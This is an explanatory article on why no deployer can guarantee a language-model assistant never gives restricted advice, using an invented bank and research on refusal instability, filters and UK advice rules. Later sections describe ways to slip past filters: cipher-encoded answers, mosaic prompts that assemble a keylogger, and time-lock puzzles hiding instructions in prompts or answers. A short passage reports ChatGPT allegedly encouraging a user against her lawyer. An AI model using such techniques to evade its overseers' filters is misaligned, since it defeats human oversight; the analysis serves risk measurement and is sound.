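# Why no organisation can guarantee that a language model will never give a certain kind of advice, and how the remaining risk is measured and accepted

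## What it means to forbid a kind of advice

Companies that offer chatbots to the public often forbid them to give certain kinds of advice, most commonly medical, legal or financial. The advice that a given system should not give is its *restricted advice*. A bank's lawyers, for example, may ask that its new assistant "never" give personal investment advice. This is an *absolute prohibition*, a rule that tolerates no failures, however rare. If a large language model writes the assistant's answers, the bank's engineers cannot honestly agree to this. They can offer a measured rate under stated conditions, such as the proportion of ordinary conversations in which customers brought up investments and this version of the model, with its current safeguards, gave advice.

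Reuters' *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* (2026) reports that in Britain, advice tailored to an individual falls under far stricter rules than broad, generic guidance. Lloyds Banking Group describes the tool it is piloting as guidance. Other firms have drawn the line elsewhere. Penny, an assistant from the Canadian company Wealthsimple, does give some financial advice, for instance on how to make the most of contributions to a retirement savings plan. Wealthsimple's firm promise, according to The Canadian Press' *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026), is that Penny won't move money or place a trade until the client confirms. That promise is easier to keep than a ban on advice, because ordinary software can hold back a payment until somebody presses a button, but it has no equally simple way to separate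 advice from information.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

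P(answer | question) = p(first token | question) × p(second token | question, first token) × …

The first few tokens drawn strongly affect the rest of the answer. Suppose a customer asks whether to move her savings into shares. An answer that happens to open with "I can't recommend" will probably go on to explain what shares are. If it opens with "At your age" instead, several of the likeliest continuations are advice. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the likeliest token.

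So a model can give different answers to the same question, and can refuse it one time and answer it the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying only the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the draws). A second model then labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation is noise in the labelling, and a change from refusal to a hedged partial answer counts as much as a change to full compliance. Requests involving copyright, where it is often unclear what the model should do, were by far the least stable, while the 15 requests about self-harm got nearly uniform treatment. The bank's concern, investment advice, looks more like copyright because it is hard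 to separate from information.

### Why training does not bring the probability to zero

The company that builds a model trains it to decline certain requests. This makes unwanted answers much less likely, but does not normally make them impossible. Softmax raises a fixed number to the power of each token's score, which always gives a result above zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that a model of this type therefore assigns some probability to every string of tokens. Engineers can rule out individual tokens by deleting the least likely ones before each draw. That helps little here, because investment advice consists of ordinary words like "you", "should" and "buy", which the assistant also needs for answers it is allowed to give.

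The usual training method, standard reinforcement learning, also largely misses rare failures. It scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely, to raise the average score. An answer that turns up once in 100,000 tries hardly changes that average. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, observe that methods targeting unwanted outputs typically reduce average performance. Their own method searches for low-scoring answers during training and makes them less likely, which improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

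In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much probability of a harmful answer remains after safety training. They put 313 plainly harmful questions, with no tricks in the wording, to five small, safety-trained open models. They first collected one answer per question at temperature 0. Then they drew 10,000 answers per question at temperature 1 and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

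| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, single try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column probably overstates the problem somewhat. An automatic judge marked the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce an average of one false hit per question. The models are also small, and the largest commercial ones may well do better. But the questions were on subjects that safety training targets most heavily, such as how to trick people into revealing their banking details. A general-purpose model has had no comparable training to avoid discussing pension funds, and if anything, its developer has trained it to be helpful on the subject.

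A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked a large model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The cause was the changing load on the server. The number of requests processed together affects the order in which the server adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally makes a different token the most likely. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that load no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test aimed at financial firms, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports perfect consistency at temperature zero for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but 12.5% for models with 120 billion.

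Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers repeatable, so an auditor can reproduce what a customer saw, but it does not make the model compliant. If the model gives forbidden advice in reply to a certain question, it will do so every time that question is asked. Chance also still enters through the customer's wording, even though the model no longer samples its answers at random. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a question could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

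### The chatbot that can only repeat approved sentences

An organisation can sensibly say that some chatbots will never give a certain kind of advice. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* describes rule-based chatbots, which use a decision tree or a database of keywords to trigger preset, limited responses. If none of those responses contains personal investment advice, no customer will ever receive it, and a lawyer can verify this by reading them all.

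Bank of America deliberately runs a large system, its assistant Erica, on this principle. Erica uses language software to work out what the customer wants, then answers from a library of more than 700 responses, according to the bank's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the bank's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, discusses language models that avoid making things up 98% of the time. He asks, "Can I be wrong 2% in telling a customer something?" and answers no.

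Erica can still match a question to the wrong response, but it cannot compose a sentence that nobody has approved. When a customer asks a question nobody foresaw, it can only suggest related topics or pass the customer to a member of staff. Steven Ramirez, a consultant whom American Banker interviewed, said the advantage of language models is that they can make inferences about situations they have not encountered before. But because a model can write new sentences for those situations, nobody can read in advance everything it might write, which makes the lawyers' "never" impossible to check.

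Bacudo (2026) reports in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* that the bank has since added generative AI to a tool that more than 18,000 customer service representatives use during calls. The software suggests next steps to the employee, who talks to the customer. This puts a human check on every answer, but it also requires an employee for every conversation.

### The bank example and its terms

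The bank in this example, which is invented along with all its numbers, wants an assistant that writes its own answers and talks to customers directly. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that offers the model to users in a product. A different organisation, the *developer*, trained the model and can change the probabilities inside it by training it further. The deployer mostly works from outside the model, by writing instructions for it and adding *guardrails*, which are safeguards that check, change or stop a model's inputs or outputs. The AI risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST, distinguishes the two roles but assigns responsibility for judging the technology to all the parties jointly.

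The assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. In 20,000 of them, the customer invites investment advice, from asking "is now a good time to buy gold?" to describing an inheritance in detail and asking what to do with it. Without safeguards, the model gives personal advice in 5% of these conversations, or 1,000 a month. For simplicity, the example counts one such answer per conversation and ignores any advice in the other 980,000.

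The bank then adds an *output filter*, a guardrail that checks each answer before or while the customer sees it. An answer containing restricted advice that reaches the customer despite the safeguards is an *escape*. Without a filter, all 1,000 answers would be escapes. How many the filter catches depends on its design and settings, and the rest are escapes.

The *escape rate* is the number of escapes divided by a stated number of conversations, so it depends on which conversations are counted. Without the filter, the bank could report the same 1,000 escapes as 5% of the conversations that invite advice or as 0.1% of all conversations. A board that hears "99.9% of conversations are free of restricted advice" may feel reassured, even though the model told one in 20 customers who raised the subject what to do with their money.

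Filters also make the opposite error, a *false block*, in which a safeguard wrongly stops a permitted question or answer. For example, a filter might stop the assistant from telling a customer how a bond differs from a share. The bank could eliminate escapes by blocking everything, but the assistant would then be useless. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that for some rules, under certain assumptions about what the model can write, no filter can avoid both escapes and false blocks.

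*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the safeguards have been applied. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are. The escape rate is therefore not a full measure of residual risk, because advising a customer to spread her savings over several funds counts the same as advising a pensioner to put everything into a single stock.

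### What a million conversations do to a small probability

At this volume, failures that would count as negligible in a demonstration become routine. Take some other failure, far rarer than the model's 5%, that strikes one conversation in a million. With 1,000,000 conversations a month, the bank should expect it once a month on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in a given month is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

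Over a year the expected number of cases is 12, and the chance of a year with none is about six in a million. Real services can be much larger. Erica averages more than 58 million interactions a month, and a generative assistant with that traffic would fail in the same way about 58 times a month.

Testing before release will hardly ever reveal such a failure. A trial of 1,000 conversations has about one chance in 1,000 of containing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the general point that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries while a deployed model may face billions, so that a model can pass a small trial and still fail in service. They also replace the single probability with one for each query. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing the unwanted behaviour, the chance of at least one failure among *n*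 queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of the total often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A handful of unusual phrasings could therefore account for a large share of the bank's escapes, and a trial that happens to omit them will make the service look safer than it is.

The engineers can still make a useful commitment. For a rule of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with an error rate that the rule's writers will tolerate, and stating the pattern of use and kind of attacker that rate assumes. The bank's commitment would specify the 20,000 monthly conversations that invite advice, the number of escapes the bank will accept among them, the versions of the model and the filter, and who decides whether an answer was advice. Measurement on real traffic is feasible. OpenAI analysed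 about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to check how well it could predict its models' behaviour before release, though these came only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The bank, likewise, can learn little from ordinary customers' conversations about how the assistant would respond to someone who sets out to trick it into giving a stock tip.

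## Turning "advice" into a rule that can be checked

The bank's figure of 1,000 unwanted answers a month is meaningful only if someone can tell whether an answer is personal investment advice. The output filter has to decide this before the customer sees the answer. The *judge*, the person or model that decides whether a tested answer contains restricted advice, has to decide it again when the bank measures its escape rate. If the filter and the judge define advice differently, the measured rate will partly reflect that difference. The bank therefore needs a written test that a stranger could apply to a transcript.

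Such tests usually separate general information from a recommendation tailored to one person's circumstances. "Bonds usually fluctuate less than shares" is information, while "at your age you should hold more bonds" is a recommendation. Recommendations are harder to classify when the assistant only implies them, or spreads them over several replies, none of which would count as advice on its own.

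### The British test for a personal recommendation

In Britain, article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, which appears under *PART II SPECIFIED ACTIVITIES*, makes it a regulated activity to advise investors on the merits of buying or selling investments. For firms that already hold authorisation for certain other financial business, as a bank would, the article applies only when they give a "personal recommendation". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, explains the term in its handbook. Under the FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, last updated in March 2026, a communication has to meet four conditions:

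1. It addresses someone as an investor or potential investor, or as an investor's agent.
2. It recommends buying, selling, holding or taking certain other steps with a particular investment.
3. It is either "presented as suitable for the person to whom it is made" or "based on a consideration of the circumstances of that person".
4. The firm does not issue it exclusively to the public.

According to the FCA's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment*, advice to invest in Japan rather than Europe is generic because it does not concern a particular investment, such as shares in a named company.

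The third condition, however, also covers hints. The FCA's example of an explicit recommendation is "this product would be the best option for you", and one of its implicit examples is "people like you tend to buy this product". A message can meet the condition even if the product is unsuitable or the firm privately thinks it is. Much depends on how the customer could understand the message, which makes chatbots easier to judge because nobody has to establish what a language model intended.

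The FCA also deals with advice that builds up over time. If a customer has told a firm about her finances and returns through the same channel for a follow-on service, she may reasonably expect the firm to use what she said. Any recommendation then counts as based on her circumstances, even if the firm ignored them. She could not expect this if she gave the details for a mortgage and later bought shares through an online service that only carries out orders. A chat is close to the first case, since the customer can scroll up and see the age and salary she gave. The judge therefore has to read the whole conversation, and earlier ones too if the assistant remembers them. The bank also cannot rely on ending each answer with "this is not financial advice", because the FCA considers a disclaimer unlikely to work where the customer could reasonably expect the firm to have considered her circumstances.

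Since April 2026 British firms have had another option, called targeted support. Under the FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support*, a firm defines groups of consumers who share a financial need and, where relevant, other characteristics, and attaches one ready-made suggestion to each group. A customer may receive the suggestion only if she has every characteristic the group requires and none that would exclude her. The suggestion can be to buy a particular product but, with some exceptions, the FCA does not define it as a personal recommendation. A firm could run such a service much as Bank of America runs Erica, using ordinary software to check the characteristics and then display text that staff have approved.

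Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* that nineteen firms have permission to offer targeted support. The finalised rules take effect in June 2027 and concern "limited scope advice", which covers one decision, such as how to invest some savings, without a full review of the customer's finances. This advice is still a personal recommendation, so a bank that forbids personal recommendations must forbid it too.

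The same words can have a different legal status when they come from a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA's published position is that people who use one are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026) disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*. An FCA board member has described the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice as increasingly blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

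### The practice of law

Restrictions on legal advice can depend even more on who gives it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two Illinois statutes. One, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law, and the other, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. People who represent themselves are exempt, but an unlicensed friend who helps them is not.

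The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI under the older statute, among other claims. It alleges that after Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim and her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT allegedly agreed that she had, and she then dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 court filings.

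If this is accurate, most reviewers would recognise the filings as legal work. They might well miss the reply about gaslighting, which implied that her lawyer was wrong about her case but may not have used any legal terms. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid legal advice needs its own definition, for example "tells the user where they stand in their own dispute, tells them what step to take, or drafts a document for it". Giving reviewers the Illinois statutes isn't enough, because they have to judge a transcript by what the replies do for the user.

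### Six answers from the bank's assistant

The bank also writes its own rule. Under it, an answer is personal investment advice if it recommends, openly or by implication, that the customer put money into, keep money in or take money out of an investment *or a type of investment*, and a reasonable customer would think the recommendation took account of her situation. The words in italics make the bank's rule wider than the British test.

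Suppose a customer writes that she is 61, will retire in four years, dislikes risk and has £40,000 in a savings account. She asks whether she should invest it. The table shows six things the assistant might say.

| Answer | Personal recommendation under the British test? | Restricted under the bank's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "An index fund holds the shares in an index, so its value follows the index." | No | No |
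| 2. "Shares have usually beaten cash over long periods, but they can fall sharply in a single year." | No | No |
| 3. "People close to retirement often keep less of their money in shares." | No, as it names no particular investment | Reviewers would disagree |
| 4. "You said you dislike risk. Of our three funds, the Cautious Fund has the lowest risk rating." | Reviewers would disagree | Reviewers would disagree |
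| 5. "Customers like you tend to choose the Cautious Fund." | Yes | Yes |
| 6. "In your position I would move the savings." | Depends on the earlier replies | Yes |

One reviewer would pass Answer 3 as a fact about other people, the kind a leaflet might contain. Another would point out that the assistant gave it to someone who had just said she was about to retire, so she would take it as advice to do the same.

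For answer 4, a reviewer could cite the FCA's view that a website may let customers filter funds by riskiness without making a personal recommendation, if it shows every fund in the category they choose. But the FCA adds that the service might become a personal recommendation if the firm presents buying those funds as the appropriate thing for the customer to do. The words "You said you dislike risk" arguably present the purchase that way.

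Answer 6 sounds the most like advice, but it names no investment. If the previous reply described the Cautious Fund, the customer will take the answer as a recommendation to buy that fund. If the conversation has only been about shares in general, the advice is generic and probably falls outside the British test. The bank's lawyers would be unlikely to accept it for that reason alone, which is why the rule is wider than the test.

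The bank can settle many disputes by adding examples to the rule and saying how each was decided, as the FCA does in an annex to its guidance. It might decide that answer 3 is acceptable unless the same reply mentions the customer's age. Reviewers can then judge that answer and similar ones consistently, but a language model will keep producing wordings that no example covers.

### How disagreement blurs the escape rate

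Suppose two reviewers read the same 20,000 conversations, in which customers invited investment advice, and each marks 1,000 as containing it. Both report a rate of 5%. If they agree on 97% of the conversations, they disagree on the other 600. Both marked 700 conversations, and each marked 300 that the other did not. The bank could report 3.5% by counting only the conversations that both marked, or 6.5% by counting those that either marked. Reading more conversations won't narrow this range, because it comes from the reviewers' different understandings of the rule.

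An agreement of 97% is also less impressive than it sounds. Two people who each marked 5% of the conversations at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.68.

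A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance.

Adding a filter probably increases the share of disputed cases, like answers 3 and 4, among the answers that still reach customers, because flat recommendations are the easiest to catch. The total number of escapes falls, but it becomes harder to state exactly. An escape rate of "0.14%" would suggest more precision than the reviewers can supply, so the bank would do better to report agreed and disputed escapes separately.

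### Google's test with simulated patients

Google researchers ran into the same difficulty when they built a medical assistant that was not supposed to give medical advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, started from AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients and works out possible diagnoses. Their version, g-AMIE, conducts the interview but leaves any "individualized medical advice" to a physician, who reviews the case afterwards. Their definition of such advice has two parts, and either is enough:

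- a specific diagnosis, tailored to the patient and based on an interpretation of their symptoms, history or test results;
- a recommendation for management, such as a treatment, medication, lifestyle change, test or referral, tailored to the patient's needs and health goals.

Three medical students applied this definition to 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations, rating each turn on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" advice. The three agreed 80% of the time. The researchers used the average ratings of the two students who agreed with each other most often, more than 90% of the time, as the reference. They then gave a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the definition and 11 labelled examples, and it matched the reference on 95.96% of the turns. That figure is probably a little high, because dropping the third student's ratings also removed some of the disagreement.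 Conversations averaged about 13 turns, so if errors fell at random, the model would misjudge at least one turn in roughly four conversations out of ten.

The same model runs g-AMIE. One agent, a copy of the model with its own instructions, talks to the patient. A second, the guardrail agent, checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if it detects advice. It may make up to three attempts per turn, a limit the researchers set to keep the patient from waiting too long. They thought instructing the first agent to avoid advice would not be enough, because worried patients may press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

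The researchers then compared g-AMIE with clinicians working under the same rule, in a randomised study of text consultations. Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scripted scenarios once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who often work under a physician's supervision. The researchers recruited 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. The actors knew they would not get a diagnosis during the consultation, but their scripts had them raise worries and ask questions, some about diagnoses. Independent physicians later rated the transcripts.

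| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |

Both rows describe the same transcripts. g-AMIE's failure rate is 10% if every consultation that a rater did not clear of advice counts as a failure, and zero if only definite cases count. In one borderline reply, g-AMIE told a patient who had reported a blood pressure reading that "a more detailed log" would be helpful. That is a small recommendation fitted to the patient, although few people would think it dangerous. A physician broke the rule much more clearly by telling a pregnant patient taking epilepsy medication, before any review, that they would order blood work and that it was important to adjust the dose.

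People who try to follow a rule against giving advice also break it, so a company that replaced its chatbot with staff would still sometimes give prohibited advice. The bank's lawyers should compare the assistant with how well the bank's staff actually follow the rule, not with perfect compliance. The study does not establish that AI follows such rules better than people do, because the clinicians had no special training for this unusual task, and physicians in particular learn to link questions about symptoms to a diagnosis. The gap between g-AMIE and the group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants was also only one consultation out of 60.

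The 90.0% figure is also rough. With 60 consultations, the 95% confidence interval from chance alone is about 80% to 95%, and only one person judged whether each consultation complied. Actors following scripts may be less insistent than frightened patients. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and a current one might do better, but the bank would have to test that with its own rule and customers' questions.

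### How wide to draw the rule

British law in effect has a broad and a narrow definition of investment advice, because firms without the relevant authorisation face a wider test than banks do. In its annex, the FCA applies both tests to a firm's website that sorts the funds it sells into risk categories based on the firm's own opinion. This is likely to be regulated advice if the firm lacks authorisation, but if the firm is authorised, it is not a personal recommendation, because every visitor sees the same list.

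A broad rule is easier to enforce than a narrow one. A reviewer or filter can often check for violations of "Never comment on the merits of an investment" one sentence at a time, while the narrow test requires reading the whole conversation and guessing what the customer would reasonably think. Reviewers will probably also agree more often about the broad rule.

A broad rule also blocks useful information. The broadest rule the bank could adopt is a ban on discussing investments at all. If enforced perfectly, it would stop the 1,000 conversations a month that contain personal advice, but also the other 19,000 in which customers ask about investments and the assistant would give them only information. Many of those customers would then look for an answer elsewhere, perhaps from a general-purpose chatbot without such a rule.

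Narrow rules can let through answers that matter to the customer. In another of the FCA's examples, a firm tells customers that their investments are poorly diversified and don't suit their purposes, and invites them to contact an adviser. This is not regulated advice as long as the firm does not identify what to sell or what to buy instead. A customer who received such a message from a chatbot might respond by selling everything.

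g-AMIE shows that a fairly broad ban need not make an assistant useless, at least when somebody else can supply what it withholds. It asked about 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians, and the patient could still receive a diagnosis and a plan after a physician's review. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The bank would need human advisers to offer anything comparable.

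One compromise is for the bank to count escapes under its own rule but set the filter to a somewhat broader one that includes doubtful answers like 3 and 4. When the filter stops an answer that the bank's rule permits, the bank records a false block. If it used the broader rule for both, it would count those answers as restricted advice correctly stopped, and its figures would omit the harm to customers who only wanted information.

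## Why no filter can be exact, and where exactness is possible

A perfect filter would stop every answer the rule forbids and let through all the others, so the bank would not have to trade escapes against false blocks. For some rules, no such filter can exist, however much computing power and engineering go into it. Nobody has proved this for a rule against investment advice, and the existing proofs are narrower than headlines suggest. Their conditions also show which promises a company can keep exactly.

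### Which rules a perfect filter could enforce

Amer and colleagues, who published the central theorem in November 2026, treat a rule, or *policy*, as a set of forbidden strings. A string is any finite sequence of characters, even if it makes no sense. The model takes a prompt and a random seed and produces a string as its answer. A *guard*, their term for a filter, is a program that reads the prompt and the answer and always finishes with a verdict, "block" or "pass". A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden answer and *permissive* if it passes every permitted one. In the bank's terms, a sound guard has no escapes and a permissive guard has no false blocks. An *exact* guard is both sound and permissive. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or passing everything.

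A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any string and correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, because software can search the text for each phrase. Other policies are undecidable even though their wording is clear.

No filter can exactly enforce the rule "Never output a program that would place a trade". Consider a program that runs a calculation and places a trade when it ends. The program breaks the rule only if the calculation does end, so an algorithm that classified all such programs correctly could also predict, for every calculation, whether it ever ends. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and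 stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

The theorem concerns a model that can emit every string, given the right prompt and seed. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. Half of the proof is short: if an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it on every answer. The other half starts from an exact guard and turns it into an algorithm that decides the policy:

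1. Take any string. The guard cannot judge it yet, because it also needs a prompt.
2. Go through all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order, run the model on each, and stop at the first pair that produces the string. The search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
3. Give the guard that prompt together with the string.
4. The guard is exact, so its verdict is correct.

These steps work for any string, so an exact guard can exist only if the policy is decidable. For an undecidable policy, using a language model as the guard does not help, because a language model is also a program. Randomness does not help either. Amer and colleagues prove that every guard that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some answer.

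A guard for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only twelve, adding a table with the correct verdicts for those twelve strings would produce an exact guard, which the theorem rules out. This holds even if nobody knows which strings they are, because the corrected guard only has to exist. The same argument works for any finite number of mistakes. A sound guard stops everything forbidden, so all its mistakes are false blocks, and it must therefore stop infinitely many permitted answers.

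If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from the code of an arbitrary filter whether that filter is sound, even if the policy is decidable. An auditor may still be able to prove that a particular filter is sound.

### What the theorem leaves open for the bank

Real models cannot emit every string, because they stop at a maximum length. Suppose the bank caps answers at 500 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are then about 10^2,500 possible answers of full length, which is far too many to list but still finite. For a finite set of answers, an exact guard always exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for each one. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct the right guard for every maximum length. Such an algorithm would decide the policy, because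 anyone could classify a string by building the guard for its length. This does not show that the guard for one particular system is impossible to build, or even that building it would take much computation.

It is also doubtful that a rule against investment advice is undecidable. Proving a rule undecidable usually means translating every program into a text that breaks the rule if and only if the program eventually stops. This is easy for rules about code, as the trading example shows. For advice, someone might try "Buy the Cautious Fund if the following program ever stops", but a reviewer would call that advice, or nonsense, without running the program.

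Amer and colleagues consider texts that cause harm through their reader. They prove undecidability for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly as instructed, with unlimited time and memory. No bank customer reads this way, and they state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

The bank's immediate obstacle is that "advice" is vague. The theorem assumes that the set of forbidden answers is already defined, and that whether an answer is forbidden does not depend on the question. The bank's lawyers have not settled every borderline answer, and under their rule the same sentence can be advice in one conversation and information in another.

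Even for an undecidable policy, infinitely many mistakes need not mean a high error rate, because the mistakes may all concern answers that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, some finite list of answers covers, say, 99% of what the model will produce. A guard that passes the permitted answers on the list and blocks everything else lets no forbidden answers through and wrongly blocks at most 1% of answers. The bank could not build this guard for an assistant that writes freely, because such an assistant rarely produces the same paragraph twice and the list would be unmanageably long. But the construction shows that the theorem does not imply that filters must work badly in practice.

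### Answers in code

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a theoretical obstacle remains even when answers are short. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to move every letter three places along the alphabet. "Buy shares" becomes "Exb vkduhv", which a filter might well pass, although the customer can easily decode it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore treat any encoded version of a forbidden answer as forbidden too if the user can decode it.

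They then assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter receives only the answer, not the code. Take a harmless answer such as "Your card will arrive on Tuesday". Under some code, this sentence means "Buy shares". The customer might be using that code, so the filter has to block the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other harmless answer, so if anything is forbidden, the filter has to block everything.

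This doesn't contradict the finding that exact guards exist for answers of limited length. Amer and colleagues explain that their policy is a fixed set of strings, while the policy in *LLM Censorship* depends on what the recipient can decode. The argument is also much weaker if the filter can read the customer's messages, which would contain the instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover filters that examine inputs and outputs together, but they argue that a user can describe a code with a complicated program, whose effect the filter may be unable to predict without running it.

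In their second attack, which they call a mosaic prompt, a user gathers harmless pieces in separate conversations. A user who wants a program that secretly records what someone types could ask for an email inviting the recipient to download a file, a function that logs keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each request could have an innocent purpose, and a filter that processes one conversation at a time cannot determine how the user will combine the results. Mosaic prompts matter less for investment advice. If a customer collects risk ratings in one conversation and typical savings patterns in another, then draws her own conclusion, the model has arguably given her information rather than advice.

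### When the model has more computing power than the filter

The code attack depends on the user and the model sharing a secret that the filter doesn't have. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need one. Companies usually choose a filter much smaller than the model it protects, because a large one would add delay and cost. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction behind a calculation that the model has time to complete but the filter doesn't.

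Their tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the original version, from 1996, the solver has to find

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, a product of two large prime numbers. As far as cryptographers know, a solver without the two primes must start from r and square it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder each time. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion.

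The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, with the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key, then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted text as random digits. The attacker then uses a language model to generate an ordinary-looking prompt, with these digits supplying the random draws that pick its tokens. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the target model can distinguish such prompts from innocent ones. The innocent prompts only have to be varied enough to leave room for the hidden digits.

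Their second theorem covers output filters, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The model hides a puzzle and an encrypted message in its answer, and how harmful the answer is depends on the message. The model makes the puzzle, so it can take a shortcut to the solution, but the filter does not have time to solve it. Their more realistic example of harm that is hard to see in advance is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients.

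The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than these theorems. Ball and colleagues prove that there are *some* models that no fast filter can protect, and they construct those models for the proof. An earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), describes the models' behaviour as contrived, but responds that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. For example, experts regarded a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that move cryptocurrency automatically) as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

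That is a good reason to distrust a small filter in front of a powerful model from an unknown source, but a weaker reason for the bank to worry about investment advice. A model does not normally search its prompts for hidden puzzles, so somebody would have to build or train it to do so. Ball and colleagues also note that an output filter is trivial to construct if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. Advice only works if the customer understands it. When she can see at once that the assistant has told her to buy a fund, a filter with similar reading ability and access to the conversation can probably detect it.

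Because a small filter has less computing power than the model, it may fail to interpret a language or an abbreviation that the model handles easily. The bank could use a filter as capable as the model, but this might roughly double the computing needed for each answer. The bank would also have to check the behaviour of a second powerful model.

### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

A developer might hope to avoid filters altogether by training the model until it almost never gives advice. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that "almost never" is not enough against someone who chooses the prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

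P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

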